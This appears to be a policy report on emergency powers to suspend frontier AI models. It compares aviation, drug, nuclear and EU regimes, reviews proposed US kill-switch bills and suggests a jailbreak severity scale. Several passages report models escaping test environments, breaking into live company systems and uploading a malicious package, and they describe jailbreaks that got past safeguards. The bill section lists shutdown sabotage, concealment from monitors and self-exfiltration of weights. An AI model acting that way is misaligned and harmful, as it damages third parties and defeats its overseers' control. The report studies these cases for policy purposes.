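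The narrow jailbreak falls short of justifying a cutoff by a much wider margin. Even if no other tool could do the same thing, making the extra capability 1, the cutoff would only break even. Any single value in that column is debatable, but several would have to be wrong for the June cutoff to look worthwhile by this calculation. Fable 5 also probably had far more than a million users.

An order that shut out only foreigners would cost lawful users less but also prevent less harm. If attackers could buy or borrow American accounts, the share of misuse that does not evade the order might fall to 0.3, and the order would avert $4.5 million of harm during a universal jailbreak. If half the lawful users were foreign, they would lose the same amount. Targeting foreigners would then bring no net gain, because attackers can pass as American more easily than lawful foreign users such as hospitals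 can.

The example leaves out the possibility of one enormous attack, which is probably the argument that matters most to officials. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance, during the 18 days, of a $20 billion attack that only this model would make possible, the benefit would rise by $20 million, more than everything else in the universal column. Nobody can check such an estimate, and an official who wants a cutoff can always choose one large enough to justify it. An official who is asked what the attack would be, and why the next best tool could not do it, would at least have to explain the estimate.

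The example also treats every lawful user alike, although some were preventing attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted release of the first Mythos model had helped selected organisations find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a cutoff halts work like that, some of the harm it prevents will happen later through flaws that nobody found in time.

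### Dangers that begin inside the company

That formula covers only misuse by outsiders. But in July 2026 an OpenAI model caused harm without any outsider asking it to. During a test, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen.

Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though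 it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

An order like the one in June would have prevented none of this. It would have cut off paying customers, who weren't involved, and left American staff free to run the same tests. Mythos 5 is an especially awkward example because the government had already cut it off once, then returned it to approved users after deciding that its safeguards, which dealt with what people might ask the model to do, were good enough.

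Speed also matters less here, because a model can finish a break-in before anyone at the company notices. A halt order would mostly limit what happened next. But if a company discovered that a model had been breaking into systems for weeks, an outside order to stop running it, including for research, would matter a great deal, particularly if managers were reluctant to lose time by pausing it. The government would need to know about the model to give such an order, and the most capable models may be unreleased. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

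A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would create the same situation as a theft. The developer could turn off every server it owned without affecting the copy. The government would therefore have to issue an order before the escape, based on evidence that the company holds.

In response to the July break-in, members of Congress introduced a House bill later that month that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Such a power would help with these dangers only if it covered models that a company was still testing or using internally.

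### Why the power may still be worth having

While Fable 5 was still offline, Uren called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argued that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a home computer, and should focus on securing computer systems. He is largely right about ordinary hacking, which no longer needs a frontier model.

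But governments rarely win such battles outright, and delay can be useful. Uren's own newsletter describes how police in several countries have been shutting down the networks that criminals use to spread malware, only for the networks to return. Bumblebee came back after about five months and SystemBC within three. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and that they became more suspicious of one another. Similarly, the shortage caused by chemical controls did some good before supply recovered.

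For a hosted model, the government can get that delay faster than with almost any other technology. If someone published a universal jailbreak for the world's best hacking model on a Friday afternoon, an order could end everyone's access that evening. No other measure would stop every user at once, including attackers the company had not yet identified. The developer could do the same without an order, and most developers would probably want to. The power matters when the developer disagrees, is slow, or fears that rivals will take its customers.

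The time gained from a cutoff is useful because the developer can repair a hosted model. Anthropic had a new classifier within about two weeks of the June order, and every user got it as soon as the model returned. A temporary shutdown is also easy to reverse, while nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or the theft of a database. An official who is unsure whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal has a fair argument for stopping the model for a day or two to find out. That argument gets weaker each day as evidence comes in and lawful users' losses grow.

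Defenders outside the company also need the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a preparation period, during which security teams with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. The work is urgent. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same month brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that some people called it "Black October", according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), and the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up.

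A few more weeks would have been valuable to defenders only if they could use the models in the meantime. The first version of the June order treated attackers and defenders alike. Lutnick's later revision, which let approved institutions use Mythos 5 again, preserved more of the benefit and did less harm. If he had started with that version, security teams in those institutions would not have lost the model. He would have needed a list of trusted users before the emergency. Anthropic already had one in Project Glasswing, though officials had doubts about some of the names on it.

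The power to cut off a model also gives the government leverage over developers. Before June, developers could treat official concern about a model as advice. Since then, Anthropic has promised officials earlier access and faster warnings, and OpenAI has delayed a release at the government's request. Safety researchers inside a company can also argue more persuasively for a slow launch, because a hasty one might end in a shutdown. This leverage may be the power's largest benefit, and the government doesn't need to use the power often to have it. But companies must believe that officials will use it for safety reasons, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to spend more on safeguards.

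The leverage is also uneven, because it works on the companies that are easiest to reach. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, but none of those techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, although it is consistent with CAISI's finding that the previous GLM model refused no exploit-building tasks. An American order can shut off Anthropic's better-guarded models within hours, but their users, including malicious ones, can then download GLM-5.3.

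## How emergency suspension powers are limited, and what AI bills propose

Lutnick's letter took effect when Anthropic received it, and export law did not require him to show evidence, set an end date or offer a hearing. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators can also act first and hear objections later, but the law limits how they do it.

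The Constitution permits the government to act before holding a hearing when delay would be dangerous. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let inspectors destroy rotten food without a hearing, because an owner whose food was sound could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that lets federal inspectors immediately halt a surface mine. The mine's operator could ask for relief and get an answer within five days.

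### Aviation

When the head of the FAA believes that an air safety emergency requires immediate action, the agency can issue an order "with or without notice", but it must then begin a proceeding on the matter at once. The FAA needed little proof to use this power to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019. On 12 March, two days after the second crash, it still saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the planes the next day, after investigators found new evidence in the wreckage and refined the satellite data on the crashed plane's path. The order cited only similarities between the two crashes that suggested a possible shared cause.

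The Boeing 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. Before ending it, the FAA published the repairs it planned to require and gave the public 45 days to comment. Anyone with a substantial interest in a grounding order can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the court can suspend the order during the case. The government paid no compensation, but Boeing set aside more than $8 billion for its airline customers.

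The FAA has a separate procedure for a single company or pilot. Airlines, manufacturers and pilots hold certificates, and the FAA can suspend or revoke one immediately by declaring an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates crashes, whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can go back to work while the appeal continues, and the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. These petitions seldom succeed, but the FAA has to defend its reasons to a body it does not control.

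An FAA order can also be narrow. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel and let airlines fly each one again once they had inspected it. The agency didn't approve an inspection method until 24 January, so the aircraft were grounded for about as long as Fable 5 was offline.

### Drugs and nuclear reactors

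The DEA can temporarily ban a drug when this is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It must consider how and how widely people abuse the drug, and the risk to public health, but it can skip the full medical evaluation that a permanent ban requires. It can't temporarily ban a medicine that federal regulators have approved. A temporary ban lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year if it has started the process for a permanent ban. Opponents can ask for a hearing during that process.

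Nobody can challenge the temporary ban directly in court. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *Touby v. United States* (1991), noting that a criminal defendant can still argue that the ban was unlawful. A company that obeyed the ban would never get that chance. A company that obeys an "is informed" letter under export law is in much the same position.

The DEA must publish a notice 30 days before a temporary ban begins, which gives people time to object. In August 2016 it announced a plan to ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many Americans take for pain or to get off opioids. Users protested, members of Congress wrote letters, and the agency withdrew the plan six weeks later, before the ban took effect. A 30-day notice period would be too slow to help against a jailbreak that attackers were already using.

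Time limits also restrict these powers less than they appear to. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban, then made it permanent in July 2025. Still, Congress had to vote each time, whereas Lutnick's letter would have stayed in force if no one had acted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful. Of the three agencies, it has the clearest standard of evidence. Its long-standing rules require the order to state the violations or hazardous conditions behind it. The operator can ask an NRC judge to suspend the order at once, arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and NRC staff have five days to respond. The staff need adequate evidence,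 meaning reliable information that would convince a reasonably cautious person, but they don't have to prove the case until the full hearing.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Nothing had gone wrong with the reactors, but neither restarted for about two years, because the order had no end date and required the owner to show that it could manage the plant properly. The Atomic Energy Act provides for compensation only if the government takes over a plant and runs it.

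### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model so far.

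The trigger for these powers is vague. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole Union. A withdrawal is more drastic, but the text requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well apply the stricter condition to withdrawals too.

The procedure gives companies more protection than the American export rules do. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and can make binding any commitments the company offers. It must give its exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul or suspend the decision. The article sets no time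 limit on a withdrawal, and a company seeking compensation would have to prove a serious breach of EU law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, Democrat of California, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican of Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI's model broke out of its test environment, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

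The Secretary must first find that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
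- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows an order only after an incident. Officials with strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster would have to wait, whereas the FAA, DEA and NRC can all act on the danger alone. The trigger is very broad in another respect, because only the second kind of incident has a threshold of harm. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order would have to be proportionate.

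The bill would probably not have covered either of the summer's big cases. In June, people got around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model itself did not sabotage, conceal or escape anything. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, so their findings may also have fallen under the exemption. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the July break-in began inside a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. OpenAI's model did reach a real company's servers, so a lawyer could argue that the incident had moved outside the test, but a law written in response to that break-in shouldn't depend on such an argument.

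The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a single model, a new model would not be covered in its first year, when officials know least about it. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

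In other ways the bill improves on the June letter. An order could stop a company from running a covered model at all, including for its own staff, and the department would have to verify compliance by audit or inspection. An order could instead slow a model down, disable one ability or suspend particular accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and tell users what was happening, and the department would have to report its reasons to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report. But information the company handed over would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so outside experts might have little to examine.

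Lieu's bill would give a company 48 hours to object and the department five days to answer, the same periods that aviation law sets for emergency certificate orders. But under the bill, the objection would go to the official who issued the order, and it would fail if the department didn't answer in time. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline to rule. That court took until late September to rule on the Pentagon's March exclusion of Anthropic.

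The bill sets no time limit on orders and provides no compensation. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it.

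| Power | Trigger | Notice | First review | Time limit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | FAA sees an air safety emergency | None needed | Appeals court, no deadline | None | None |
| FAA emergency action on a certificate | FAA declares an emergency | None needed | NTSB, within 5 days of a petition | Appeal decided within 60 days | None |
| DEA temporary ban | Imminent hazard to public safety | 30 days | Only as a defence to criminal charges | 2 years, plus 1 | None |
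| NRC immediate order | Safety or a wilful violation, on adequate evidence | None needed | NRC judge | None | Only if the government runs the plant |
| EU Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | 10 working days, unless urgent | The Commission, then the EU's General Court | None | Only for a serious breach of EU law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | An incident has occurred | None needed | The same department, within 5 days of a petition | None | None |
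| June 2026 export letter | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | None needed | Very limited | None | None |

### Proposals still taking shape

Other proposals leave more of these details open. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that Reuters reported in September, citing aides and a lobbyist. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As reported, this power covers new releases, so it might not allow the government to cut off a model already in use. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating how much power the government should have, and had not published any text.

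The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November, is closer to a cutoff power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process for companies. Unlike Lieu's bill, it would apparently let officials act before any incident. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the wording.

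California could separately adopt a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The blog criticises both California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for relying on judgement without specifying what evidence would be enough. That is a fair criticism of a summary, but the FAA has used an equally loose trigger for decades, and the limits on its power mostly apply after it acts.

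California also wants companies to have containment procedures verified in advance. Anthropic took hours to go offline on 12 June, and part of that time was spent arguing. If a model were attacking other systems, a company that had never rehearsed a shutdown might need that long just to work out how to do it.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on private inspectors. The Commerce Department would license organisations to assess whether each large developer's safety plan was adequate, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also require developers to report certain incidents, including theft of a model's weights (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A new under secretary would hold the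 department's powers, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official, so Lutnick or a successor would still have considerable influence.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had shown lawmakers its own draft proposal, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics accused the company of letting technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable, in a dispute that was apparently about a figure of 50 people. Any threshold invites that accusation, including the ten deaths in Lieu's bill. The objection is much stronger if officials have to wait for the deaths than if the number only describes the size of the danger they must foresee. Anthropic has an interest in a narrow power, since it is the only company that has had to shut down its models under the existing one.

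### Objections from both sides

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, oppose any new power. Johnson said in September that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). An emergency power over one model is much narrower than a moratorium, and the June shutdown didn't stop Anthropic from developing other models. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June shutdown showed that the government does have such power, but export law puts almost no limits on how a president uses it, and most of the bills would add some.

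Some critics think a compulsory off switch would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. An article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, compares Lieu's bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. A researcher found a flaw in it the following year, and the plan collapsed. The article recommends compulsory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead.

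The comparison doesn't fit hosted models well, because Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5 without adding anything to it. It fits copies that run inside a customer's closed network much better. If the department interpreted the bill to cover those copies, developers would have to build in a remote shutdown channel, and an attacker who found it could turn off a hospital's or an army's AI when it was most needed. Congress could avoid this by making the customer responsible for shutting down its own copy.

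Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The proposals disagree about who would use it. Lieu would give the power to Homeland Security, Obernolte and Trahan would give it to Commerce, and California would keep a kill switch for the state. Trahan argues for Commerce because the public can see what it does, whereas a security agency would work out of sight. But the Commerce Department acted by private letter in June, which weakens that argument.

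Other critics want stronger laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes a weak federal standard that overrides state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports Lieu's bill. But he told Roll Call (2026) that the Great American AI Act, a House draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, "falls short". That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. According to Trahan's summary, published on 19 November, a revised FRONTIER Act would preserve stricter state laws.

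Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted a pause. People who think that building such systems is itself dangerous would consider an emergency power triggered by an incident report far too late.

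### Jailbreak severity as a trigger

None of these proposals would specify how an official should respond to a report like Amazon's, but the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies might. Anthropic says the scale's first two criteria, capability gain and breadth, measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, while the other two, ease of use and discoverability, measure how soon the jailbreak becomes a real problem. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high for ease of use, while one that needs skilled prompting and many attempts scores low.

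An official who just added up the scores would make mistakes. The example below scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The scores are invented, though the first row follows Anthropic's account of the June technique.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique, June 2026 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreak known to one expert | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

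The totals are almost equal, but the first jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the second could be disastrous. A better rule would use capability gain and breadth to decide whether a cutoff is justified, and the other two scores to decide how quickly to act. Amazon's technique would then never justify a cutoff, however easy it was. The universal jailbreak would qualify, but officials could probably give the developer a few days to repair the model quietly. If somebody posted that jailbreak online, its last two scores would rise to 4, and waiting would no longer be reasonable.

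Officials could also use the scores to decide when to end a cutoff. Capability gain falls when a rival or open-weight model catches up, so requiring officials to rescore the jailbreak every week would end an order once it stopped being useful. The 1995 shortage of methamphetamine ingredients wore off in a similar way, but no one was required to check whether it had.

Anthropic designed the scale mainly to guide developers' own responses. It says it will begin deploying protective measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government trigger would have to come earlier. Officials would also need to decide who scores jailbreaks, because a company has a reason to score its own model's jailbreaks low and its competitors' high. CAISI could do it, since it already tests safeguards. But it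 belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, so a company would want someone outside the department to hear an appeal.

Even a perfect scale would not cover models that break into other systems by themselves, as several did during tests in the summer.

### 12 June under the aviation rules

If the FAA's procedure for emergency action on a certificate had applied to AI models, officials could still have ordered the models offline on Friday 12 June, the day after Amazon's warning, with the order taking effect that day. They would not have needed to prove that the bypass was serious, and Anthropic would have had no right to a hearing first. Customers would have lost Fable 5 that night, as they did, and neither they nor Anthropic would have received compensation.

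The order would have stated the facts that officials thought amounted to an emergency, so Anthropic could have answered the Amazon report on the first evening instead of guessing at the grounds. It would also have applied to the product, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners, whom the company had no way of identifying. Officials could have tried a narrower order, like the one on the 171 aircraft. For example, they could have told Anthropic to send every request involving software vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8 until it had fixed the bypass, which hospitals and law firms would hardly have noticed.

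Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday, so it would have had until 5:21 pm on Sunday 14 June to ask an independent board to decide whether there was an emergency. The board would have had to answer by Friday 19 June. By then Anthropic could probably have shown that other models found the same flaws, since its testers needed only the Amazon report and access to those models. If the board had agreed with Anthropic, both models could have returned 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the controls. If it had agreed with the government, the deadline for a final decision would have been 11 August, long after the negotiated end of the controls.

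Anthropic might not have petitioned. Companies that depend on a regulator's goodwill often prefer to negotiate, and Anthropic chose not to sue in June. But if Anthropic could have obtained a ruling within five days, the government would have had more reason to share its evidence during negotiations. If the board's members had security clearances, officials who suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak could have shown them why.

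The board would have struggled to decide whether there was an emergency, because nobody had approved Fable 5's design and no rule defined how well its safeguards had to work. Aviation regulators seldom have this problem, since the FAA can compare an aircraft with the design it approved and the safety standards that every manufacturer must meet. The FAA's emergency procedure works as well as it does partly because the agency issues certificates first, so people who want a fair emergency procedure for AI models but oppose licensing them will face the same problem as the board.

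When the FAA finds a dangerous part, it grounds every aircraft that has that part, whoever built it. In Anthropic's tests, models from three companies could write the exploit in the Amazon report. A regulator following the same practice and accepting those tests would have had to restrict all of these models or none. If its concern was instead Mythos 5's overall hacking skill, it would have had to say so in the order, and Anthropic could have responded.
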